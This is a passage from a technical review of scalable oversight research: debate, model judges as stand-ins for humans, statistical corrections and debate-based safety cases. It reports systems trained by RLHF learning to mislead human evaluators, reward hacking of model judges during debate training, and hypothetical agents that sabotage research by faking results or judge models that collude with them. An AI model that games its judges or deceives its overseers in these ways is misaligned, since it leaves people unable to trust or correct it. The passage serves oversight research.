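Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the system got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing. People spent about as long on the answers as before, so they had not simply become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the systems became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

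A developer who saw only the training reward would have concluded that the systems had improved. Checking the systems' answers against the correct ones would have shown that they hadn't, but it wouldn't have shown whether people would notice. A more accurate model judge might have rejected the wrong answers, making the systems look easy to supervise. If a weaker judge had accepted the wrong answers, the developer still wouldn't have known whether people would accept them too.

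The programming reward agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as two people agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. Human verdicts correlated with true correctness at 0.49. The reward resembled human judgment partly because it missed the same errors, so a system that learned to score well on it also learned to satisfy people. High agreement with people makes a judge useful for predicting this danger, but does not make it safe to train on.

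#### A dispute about the set-up

Later work has weakened the evidence from the story task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the stories short. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could not check the answers. Under these conditions, training could teach the system little except to make its answers sound correct.

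Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving both the system and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly improved, but it also didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study.

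*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. But the people in the team's study had the story for three minutes, so they had more information than the reward model.

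The human measurements are still valid for the systems that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is unclear whether ordinary training would produce such systems. The programming result is the stronger evidence, although the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this truncation explained most of the effect. But only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant ($p = 0.049$).

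This dispute is also relevant to the common practice of withholding a text from a capable judge. In a debate, an opponent can quote the hidden text to refute a false claim, but when a single system is trained without an opponent, a judge that can't see the text has no way to reward true claims over false ones.

### Debate training with a model judge

An opponent might keep the judge accurate while the system trains. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task well. The system was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the system could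 at first, but the system soon overtook it.

In the baseline, the system wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The system's reward $r$ was the share of votes that called the answer correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the system criticized the solution before the vote and earned $1 - r$. Both copies learned from the results. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

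Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

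of the gap. This is a gain of only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Where nobody knows the correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there.

Part of that stability may come from slower learning. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the system to write solutions, so it had less opportunity to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. But a test with a weakened judge suggests that debate also helped. The judge stayed more reliable with a critic than without one, and was most reliable when the system could reply to the criticism.

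The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They report that in a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious criticism.

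#### Why the result does not yet cover people

A company could use an older model to supervise a newer one in this way, so the main uncertainty for training from AI feedback is whether the result extends beyond mathematics. The researchers measured accuracy against known answers, so the gain is real regardless of who the judge is.

It is unclear whether debate would keep a human judge reliable during training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and the system it judged have similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable AI system may fail in different ways than the model judge did. The word limits suited this judge, and people might need different ones. People also can't give eight fresh verdicts on every solution over thousands of training steps.

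A trick that works on one judge may not work as well on another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a system learned to exploit its judge, a small Qwen model, but the same behavior worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. A second model can therefore catch some of what the training judge misses, though a trick that fails on Claude may still work on a person.

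Experimenters can check a judge by having people rate output from the trained systems. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from eleven models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge ranked the responses about as a human rater did, with a correlation of 0.83 with the other raters' average, compared with 0.82 for a person. However, it scored some types of response as less harmful than people did, so the researchers used it to track changes during training rather than absolute levels. A similar check should also report agreement separately for early and late stages of training, because a judge that fails only at the end could still have a good overall correlation.

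The corresponding test for debate training would show people solutions from several stages of the baseline and debate runs, with the critic's comments for the debate runs. The main measure would be how often people accept wrong solutions. If each person judges only one solution, about 70 wrong solutions per system would usually be enough to detect a 24-point difference, the size of the rise Wen and colleagues found on the story task. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 wrong solutions per system.

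Even a good result would apply only to systems that had learned to satisfy Flash Lite, not to systems that had learned what persuades people by training on human verdicts. To test the second kind, researchers could train the debaters against a reward model built from human verdicts on debates, then have different people judge the resulting debates.

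## Correcting model results with a small human sample

An experimenter who can afford a few hundred human verdicts can use them to correct the results from a model judge. The corrected result is about people even if the model judges very differently from them, but a poor stand-in then adds almost nothing to the human verdicts. The steps are:

1. Pilot the experiment on simulated participants to find faults in its design.
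2. Fix the hypothesis, the analysis and the model's version and prompt.
3. Have people judge a random subset of the transcripts, in every condition.
4. Estimate the model's error from the transcripts that both have judged.
5. Correct the model's result.
6. Report both the original and the corrected figures.

### Piloting on simulated participants

Simulated participants can be useful in a pilot even if they are a poor guide to human answers, because a pilot tests the experiment rather than the participants. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *UnexpectedParrots* for their tool, which looks for faults in surveys and experiments. A question that people could read in four incompatible ways is a bad question, whether a person or a model came up with the readings. The tool writes 50 varied personas, has a model answer every question as each of them, and saves the reasoning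 the model produces before answering. Another model then searches the reasoning for misreadings and gaps.

One researcher tried the tool on her survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. It flagged a question about whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, which was being put to people who had said they owned no phone. She had recently found and fixed similar problems during fieldwork.

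In a test on a survey about AI-generated misinformation, the tool reported 82 faults, while Claude Opus 4.6 reported 34 from reading the survey without a simulation. A $200 human pilot with six people was less useful. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3, and the averages were 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for Opus 4.6 and 1.53 for people. The tool found 49 important faults that Opus 4.6 missed, and Opus 4.6 found 11 that the tool missed. But the tool used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write its criticisms, so the simulation may not explain all of the tool's advantage.

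A dry run can also test the code and the analysis. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a written protocol into a program that shows material to simulated participants, collects their answers and analyzes them. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew well, and all twelve wanted to use it before collecting human data. For a debate experiment, a dry run could reveal that the program scores the wrong side as correct. It could also reveal that the same side always speaks first on a given story, which made the order effect in the detective-story debates hard to interpret.

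Pilots become risky when researchers use the results to decide what to leave out of the human study. Gröner and Chiou tested two learning methods with GPT-4o as the editor. Both methods stopped improving after the first round, so the researchers gave people 10 summaries to edit instead of 20. One of the methods never improved with people, and the shortened study can't show whether it would have improved later.

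### Fixing the analysis and choosing the human sample

Model judges make it easy to try many versions of a procedure, so the best result will be partly luck. Suppose an experimenter tests forty equally good versions on 400 debates each, and the model judge is right about 70% of the time. Each accuracy has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the best of the forty will look about five points better than the average. Before any person judges a debate, the experimenter should therefore choose the version and write down the predicted result, the scale of comparison, the number of human judges and the rules for excluding them.

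The model's version and prompt need to stay fixed too, because tuning the prompt on the human verdicts would hide some of the model's error. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, showed a similar problem with housing price data. When they used the same data to train a predictor and to correct it, the confidence intervals were too narrow. An experimenter who wants to use human verdicts to improve the prompt should collect a separate set.

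People should judge a random subset of the transcripts because the correction assumes that the model makes the same errors, on average, on the rest. Suppose the model is right on 78% of all debates, and people judge only the ones it got wrong and are right on 59% of those. The model's accuracy on those debates is zero by definition, so the correction would be +59 points and the corrected accuracy would be 137%. An experimenter can include more of the difficult debates, but must then weight each verdict by the inverse of the probability that its debate was chosen.

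A random sample can also stop being random if people drop out. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of a missing answer depends on the answer itself, every method they tested gave biased estimates, including using human data alone. In a debate experiment, this could happen if confused judges are more likely to quit. In Gröner and Chiou's study, exclusions were most common among people assigned to one learning method, possibly because it took longer to load. Experimenters should make waiting times equal across conditions and report how many people each condition lost.

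### The corrected average

The standard method for the correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of predictions from any model, and it builds on a long-established method from survey sampling. The corrected mean is the model's mean on the large set plus the average difference between people and the model on the shared set:

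$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the person is right on shared transcript $i$ and 0 if not, and $f(X_i)$ is the same for the model. The model has also judged $N$ other transcripts $\tilde X_j$. If the model is eight points too accurate, this will tend to show up in both sets and cancel out. The standard error is

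$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

Suppose a model judges 10,000 debates and is right on 78% of them. People and the model both judge another 200, on which people are right 70% of the time and the model 78%, and they give the same verdict 66.1% of the time. These figures are close to those for the persona judges in the study of COVID-19 claims. The corrected accuracy is

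$$78\% + (70\% - 78\%) = 70\%$$

The person and the model disagree on 33.9% of the shared debates, so the variance of $Y-f$ is $0.339 - 0.08^2 = 0.333$. The variance of the model's verdicts is $0.78 \times 0.22 = 0.172$, which gives

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.333}{200} + \frac{0.172}{10{,}000}} = 0.041$$

The standard error from the 200 human verdicts alone is $\sqrt{0.21/200} = 0.032$. Adding 10,000 model judgments raises it to 0.041, which makes the estimate less precise.

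The correction subtracts the model's verdicts on the 200 shared debates, which adds their random variation to the estimate. If the model and people tended to be wrong on the same debates, much of this variation would cancel out. In this example their errors are nearly unrelated, so very little of it cancels. With these accuracies, the correlation between their errors would have to exceed 0.46 for the untuned correction to beat the human verdicts alone.

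### Giving the model the right weight

A later version of the method avoids this loss by giving the model less weight when it predicts people badly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, write the estimate as

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the human mean, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the model's means on the large and shared sets. With $\lambda = 0$ the model has no influence, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the untuned estimate. The best weight is

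$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, the person and the model are both right on 57.05% of the debates. If their errors were independent, this would be 54.6%, so the covariance is 0.0245. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation $\rho$ of 0.13, and the best weight is 0.14. If the model had scored 80% on the 10,000 debates instead of 78%, the untuned estimate would be two points higher and the tuned estimate 0.3 points higher.

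Putting the best weight into the formula for the variance shows how many human verdicts the combined data are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2/(1+n/N)}$$

For a correlation of 0.13, this is 203, so the 10,000 model judgments help about as much as three extra human ones. Even an unlimited number of model judgments would leave the total at 203. The table shows how the gain grows as the correlation rises if the accuracies stay the same.

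| Correlation with people | Agreement with people | Standard error, untuned | Standard error, tuned | Worth in human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | – | 3.2 points | 200 |
| 0.13 | 66% | 4.1 points | 3.2 points | 203 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points | 265 |
| 0.8 | 92% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 537 |

A correlation of 0.8 is close to the maximum for these accuracies, since even a model that was right whenever the person was right would reach only 0.81. In the COVID-19 study, the GPT-4o judge without a persona had a correlation of about 0.24 with people, so 10,000 of its judgments would be worth about 12 human verdicts.

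An experimenter can use these numbers to decide whether to buy model judgments. Human verdicts in the detective-story study cost $4.50 each. If 10,000 model judgments replaced only three verdicts, they would save $13.50, so they would be worth buying only if each cost less than about a seventh of a cent. At a correlation of 0.8, the same 10,000 judgments would replace about $1,500 of human work.

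Disagreement between people limits how much even the best model can add. The best possible prediction for a debate is the share of people who would judge it correctly, and a single person's verdict still varies around that share. If two people's verdicts on the same debate correlate at $c$, no prediction can correlate above $\sqrt{c}$ with one person's verdict. With $c = 0.19$, the limit is 0.44, and 200 human verdicts plus 10,000 predictions give at most the precision of 246 human verdicts. To approach this limit, the model would have to give the probability that a person judges the debate correctly, because a plain verdict leaves that out.

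The experimenter also has to estimate the weight. A correlation of 0.13 from 200 verdicts has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the model might not help at all. Using the same verdicts to set the weight and to correct the mean can introduce a small bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating language systems, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the model is biased. An experimenter with an earlier human sample could use it to set the weight.

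The report on this experiment should give both the model's 78% and the corrected figure of 70%, which has a margin of error of about 6 points, so that readers can see how far the model was from people. The 8-point difference has its own margin of error of about 8 points, so 200 shared verdicts are barely enough to show that this model is more accurate than the people it stands in for.

### Comparing two procedures

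Most oversight experiments ask whether one procedure beats another, which takes more people than measuring a single accuracy. The difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Measuring an accuracy of 70% to within 5 points takes about 320 human verdicts. Measuring the difference between two procedures with accuracies of 70% and 80% to the same precision takes about 570 verdicts for each, or 1,140 in total.

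An experimenter who only wants to know whether there is a difference needs fewer. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of verdicts per procedure is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference between accuracies of 70% and 80% takes about 290 verdicts per procedure. Debate's lead over consultancy with human judges has usually been close to that ten-point difference. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 verdicts per procedure.

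A good stand-in can reduce the number of human verdicts needed. With 10,000 model judgments for each procedure and a correlation of 0.5 between model and human verdicts within each, the experimenter would need about 220 human verdicts per procedure instead of 290. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the 290 to about 107, but a correlation of 0.13 would reduce it by only four or five.

Each procedure needs its own correction, because a model's error can differ between them. In the story experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate than people, by 12 points with debate and 24 points with consultancy. If the experimenters had collected human verdicts only for debate and added 12 points to both of the model's results, they would have estimated human accuracy with consultancy at 66% instead of 78%, and debate's lead at 22 points instead of 10.

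The formulas above also assume that every verdict is independent, which is not true when one person gives several. If each person gives $m$ verdicts and any two of them have correlation $r$, the experimenter needs $1 + (m-1)r$ times as many verdicts. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 448 debate verdicts in the COVID-19 study, nearly nine from each person, equivalent to about 320 independent ones. Recruiting more people for fewer verdicts each reduces the problem, though each new person needs time to learn the task.

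Using the same questions for both procedures can reduce the number of verdicts needed, because differences in question difficulty then partly cancel out. People who judge a question under one procedure should then not judge it under the other.

Experimenters should also recruit more people than the calculation requires. Gröner and Chiou needed 76 recruits to end up with 30 usable participants.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a labeler

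Developers sometimes want a model to take over all the labeling, without human verdicts on later items to correct it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for whether this is justified. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the test checks whether the model agrees with the group as well as one of its members does.

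The test leaves out each person in turn. For every item, it compares how well the model and the omitted person match the remaining labelers. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats person $j$ if the data show that

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

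The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the model would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled labelers and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons.

At least one of the six models passed on nine of the ten datasets, though some needed a particular prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like judging a debate, in which labelers choose the better of two chatbot conversations.

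The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rarely practical in a debate experiment. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by no more than about 10%. About 100 items were often enough, but with three labels each, they require 300 human verdicts.

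Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). The researchers recommend the test only when chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2, because otherwise there is little shared judgment for the model to preserve.

Passing either test doesn't make a model a good stand-in for a human judge in an oversight experiment. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer. This is useful in a labeler, because a majority is often more reliable than one person, but a stand-in should make the errors that individual people make.

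A model that is always right would easily pass the test with 100 questions if it were compared with three people who are each right on 70% of questions and make independent errors. The model would match two of the people at least as well as the third does on 97% of questions, and the third would match them at least as well as the model does on 85%. The model would pass even though its accuracy is 30 percentage points too high for a stand-in.

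### Human participants who use language models

All these methods assume that the human verdicts come from people, but online participants may be getting them from a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes running the same five-minute survey on the recruitment sites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its detection rules flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All of them were in the United States and had approval rates above 98%, so a good record on the site was little protection.

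The Prolific figure comes from only four people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that different detection methods (automatic classifiers, behavioral signs and participants' own reports) gave different estimates. It also warns that people can now hand a whole study to an AI agent that operates the browser for them.

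Participants who take their answers from a language model are particularly damaging in a validation study because they make the stand-in look better. Suppose some participants in the earlier example had copied their verdicts from the model being tested. If 8% had done so, the correlation would rise from 0.13 to 0.19. If 84% had, the apparent human accuracy would rise from 70% to 77%, agreement with the model from 66% to 94%, and the correlation to 0.84. The experimenter would conclude that the model was an excellent substitute for people, even though most of the comparison was between the model and itself. Participants who used a different model would cause a smaller error of the same kind.

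The simplest safeguard is the choice of recruitment site, given the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Experimenters can also look for groups of participants with closely related internet addresses; such groups made up 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk sample and none of the Prolific one. The study page can record pasted text and time spent in other windows, or include a hidden instruction that a person would not see but a model might follow. A minimum reading time catches careless people but may miss an AI agent, which can wait before answering.

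The strongest check for whether online participants are using a language model is to have some people judge the same transcripts in a supervised room or on a monitored call. If the online participants agree with the model much more than the supervised participants do, some of them are probably using one. The two groups need to be otherwise similar, because students in a laboratory may differ from online workers for reasons unrelated to model use.

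Experimenters should decide before the study which signs will disqualify a participant, and report the results with and without the people they exclude. Detection rules will sometimes flag people who write fluently or work quickly. If those people also judge debates better than average, removing them will make human oversight look worse than it is.

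## Deciding which conclusions still hold for people

A conclusion from an experiment with model judges still holds for people if the plausible difference between model and human judgments is too small to overturn it. The smaller the margin behind a claim, the more closely the models have to match people. A rough match can support a claim with a thirty-point margin, but a three-point margin requires models that judge almost exactly as people do.

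### The survival test

Suppose one procedure beats another by $D$ points with model judges, and the lead with human judges may differ from this by up to $E$. The human lead then lies between $D-E$ and $D+E$, and the ranking is safe only if

$$E < |D|$$

A stand-in can be much less accurate than people and still have a small $E$. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are people's accuracies with the two procedures, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the model's, the two leads differ by

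$$(h_1 - h_2) - (m_1 - m_2) = (h_1 - m_1) - (h_2 - m_2)$$

A model that does 20 points worse than people with both debate and consultancy still gives the right difference between the two procedures. If it matches people with debate but does 15 points worse with consultancy, it overstates debate's advantage by 15 points.

The best available measure of this gap comes from the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same questions without having read the stories. Debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points with human judges and 22 with the model, a gap of 12. If $E$ is 12, a model-judged lead of 22 points on 400 questions passes the test, because its margin of error is about 6 points. On 47 questions, the same lead fails because its margin is about 19 points. A four-point gain, such as the one GPT-4-Turbo got from taking the majority of its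 repeated verdicts, fails because it is much smaller than $E$.

Twelve points is a very rough estimate of how far results from models and people differ, because the gap has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The true value could be zero or as much as 30. Carro and colleagues' experiment suggests a gap of about 6 points in the opposite direction, since debate's lead was larger with people than with Claude Sonnet 4. If such gaps vary around zero across experiments, these two values would fit a standard deviation anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. An experimenter also can't correct a model's lead by subtracting 12 points, because the next stand-in may understate the lead.

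$E$ is probably smaller when the two procedures demand similar things of the judge. Questioning a consultant and comparing two debaters take different skills, so $E$ is probably larger for that pair than for two debate prompts that differ by a sentence, though nobody has measured how much larger. An experimenter who can't defend a value for $E$ can still report $|D|$ as the difference between human and model judges that would overturn the ranking, and readers can decide whether a difference that large is plausible.

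### Whether a procedure works, and how well

The claim that a procedure can work at all is the one most likely to hold for people. GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance when it answered questions about the hidden stories without help, but it was right 76% of the time after a debate. The debates must therefore have contained enough evidence to identify the right answer in many cases, and an attentive person could use the same evidence.

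This inference fails if the model relies on something a person would miss. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, and reduced the problem by choosing more tempting wrong answers. A person would notice an open concession, but a judge built on the same model as the debaters might also recognize subtler signs of reluctance.

When a procedure fails to help a model, that is weaker evidence about whether it would help people. The model may have already known the answers, or it may have been poor at weighing arguments. Debate about little-known technology helped people but not Claude Sonnet 4, so someone who tested it only on that model would have dropped a useful procedure.

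A claim that one procedure beats another has to pass the survival test. Debate's advantage over consultancy on hidden stories is large enough to pass, and the human judges' results confirmed it. Most rankings of prompts, word limits and panel sizes are based on differences of a few points, so they are better treated as suggestions for what to test with people.

The size of a benefit measured with a model doesn't carry over to people. On the stories, debate's advantage was more than twice as large with the model as with people, but on technology it was about a quarter as large, so no fixed conversion factor would work. Estimating the size for people requires human verdicts, either alone or combined with model judgments through a statistical correction.

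### Stronger debaters

Many people hope that debate will become more reliable as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this with twenty debaters built from four language models. To make a debater more persuasive, they generated several versions of each argument and kept the one GPT-4-Turbo preferred, or had the debater revise its argument after criticism. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

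GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments, rated the debaters' persuasiveness and gave the verdicts. The pattern also appeared with two other model judges, but people judged only three of the debaters. Khan and colleagues write that their findings generalize to human judges. That is right for debate's advantage over consultancy, but three debaters are too few to establish the pattern with human judges.

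A trend is also harder to carry over than a single comparison, because the difference between judges can change along the way. Let $m(s)$ be the model's accuracy with debaters of strength $s$, and $g(s)$ the amount by which it exceeds people's. People's accuracy is $m(s) - g(s)$, so it rises only while

$$m'(s) > g'(s)$$

If each increase in the debaters' strength adds two points to the model judge's accuracy and three points to the gap between the model and human judges, the model improves while people get worse. Stronger debaters could widen the gap by knowing more about what persuades people. Khan and colleagues also warn that their debaters were trained in ways that favor honesty, and that debate may not suit deceptive models. The claim that debate will keep improving for human judges is therefore unsupported.

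### Failures that appear only with model judges

Whether a failure carries over to people depends on its cause. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debates, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell because the debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. A person who can't see the story couldn't catch an invented passage either, so people would probably fail in the same way, although Khan and colleagues ran this test only on models.

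GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Khan and colleagues attribute the drop to the weaker model's poor deliberation. People might also lose track of a long debate. A failure that comes from the model judge remains a hypothesis about people until someone tests them, so an experimenter should neither dismiss it nor abandon the procedure because of it.

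### Claims about AI feedback

An experiment about AI feedback doesn't use a model in place of a person, so its result needs no human confirmation. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues added a critic to training, and their result is about Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model becomes a stand-in only when someone cites that result as evidence about human supervision.

### A safety argument that depends on human judgment

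Results from model judges give the least support to the claim that a procedure resists an adversary, because an adversary searches for the weaknesses of the particular judge it faces. Developers would need this claim if they used debate to show that a powerful system is safe.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows where it would fit. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. This one, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacenter for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a paper. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Developers use debate to train the agent to be honest, and they keep training it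 while it is in use.

The safety case has four claims: that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, that its error rate stays low while it is in use, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't yet support a strong argument of this kind.

The claim about correct answers depends on human judgment. Since people can't check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process called M, which would work through every possible argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every branch. A real debate follows only one branch, much as a game of Go between strong players follows one of many possible lines and still indicates which moves were best. If debate gives the same answers as M, and M's answers are true, then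 the agent's answers are true. But M's answers can be true only if its judges are good enough.

In the sketch, the judge is a simulation $S$ of human judgment $H$. The developer has to limit the systematic error of people relative to reality and that of the simulation relative to people. For questions with one right and one wrong answer, the error rates combine as

$$P(S\text{ wrong}) \le P(H\text{ wrong}) + P(S \ne H)$$

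If people are wrong on 5% of questions and the simulation disagrees with them on 10%, the simulation could be wrong on up to 15%. Buhl and colleagues apply the requirement only to systematic error because they expect random errors to average out during training.

To limit human error, they suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, as in mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other subjects. When nobody knows the answers, researchers can look for known biases but will miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error has to be. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. UK AISI's online summary lists it as one of three key assumptions needed for debate to reward what developers want.

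Buhl and colleagues' main concern about the simulation is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest testing whether it is capable of such deception. That test would miss the unintended mismatches found in experiments with stand-ins, where a model knows more than people do or falls for different arguments. A developer would also have to compare the simulation with people on the kinds of questions that the trained debaters produce.

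A mistake at this stage affects the final claim about disasters. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and needs 50 bad ones to sabotage the research. If the developer estimates an error rate of 1%, it expects 20 bad actions and considers the run safe. But if the judge has missed a type of error and the true rate is 4%, the expected number is 80.

Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to AI research partly because they expect less human bias there than on moral or emotional questions. However, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that many tasks in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, have no clear criteria and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Research by AI agents would then contain undetected errors even if no agent was trying to sabotage it, and the resulting safety assessments could be convincing but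 wrong.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection to safety cases for alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, and the paper argues that alignment researchers seldom do enough of this. Using a safety case this way for a simulated judge would mean repeating the comparison with people whenever the judge, the debaters or the type of question changed.

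### Errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how debate could tolerate human errors that nobody has located. He treats people as an oracle $H$, something the procedure can put questions to, and assumes that they are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of them:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

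Here $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, meaning how often each kind comes up. The assumption limits the number of errors without specifying where they are.

Irving then changes the rules of debate. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it, but Bob may now choose up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes. Alice can win only if her argument holds up despite these changes. If her case depends on one answer, Bob can reject it, but a case with several independent supports may still hold. Because Bob could have chosen exactly the questions that people get wrong, an argument that survives his best choice is also safe from their actual errors.

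This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob's set would also be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it which answers to reject for each question. A random sample would show whether it rejects too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

#### Questions that an opponent selects

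The limit $\varepsilon$ has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution of questions. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that reach them once debaters have learned to play well. The two can be very different. If debate makes no question more than $c$ times as common as it normally is, then

$$P(H\text{ wrong in debate}) \le c\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and all of these errors involve one kind of statistical argument. If debaters learn to steer half of their debates to such arguments, $c$ is 50 and people are wrong in half of the debates, even though their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

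An average error rate from a model judge is even less informative, because the 1% of questions the model gets wrong may not be the ones people get wrong. Debaters trained against the model will learn to seek out its weaknesses. People who then judge those debates may do well only because the debaters haven't learned to exploit human weaknesses. People could do much worse against debaters that had adapted to them.

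Testing more ordinary questions is an inefficient way to find these weaknesses. If people make no errors on 300 questions, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but a weakness could still affect one question in a thousand. An experimenter would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing that weakness at least once, while a trained opponent could produce that kind of question every time.

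Irving points out that experimenters can at least observe the questions debaters produce. They can sample questions from the trained debaters and ask people to answer them, though further training will change the questions and someone still has to know the right answers.

#### How large an error rate to assume

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would set $\varepsilon$. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

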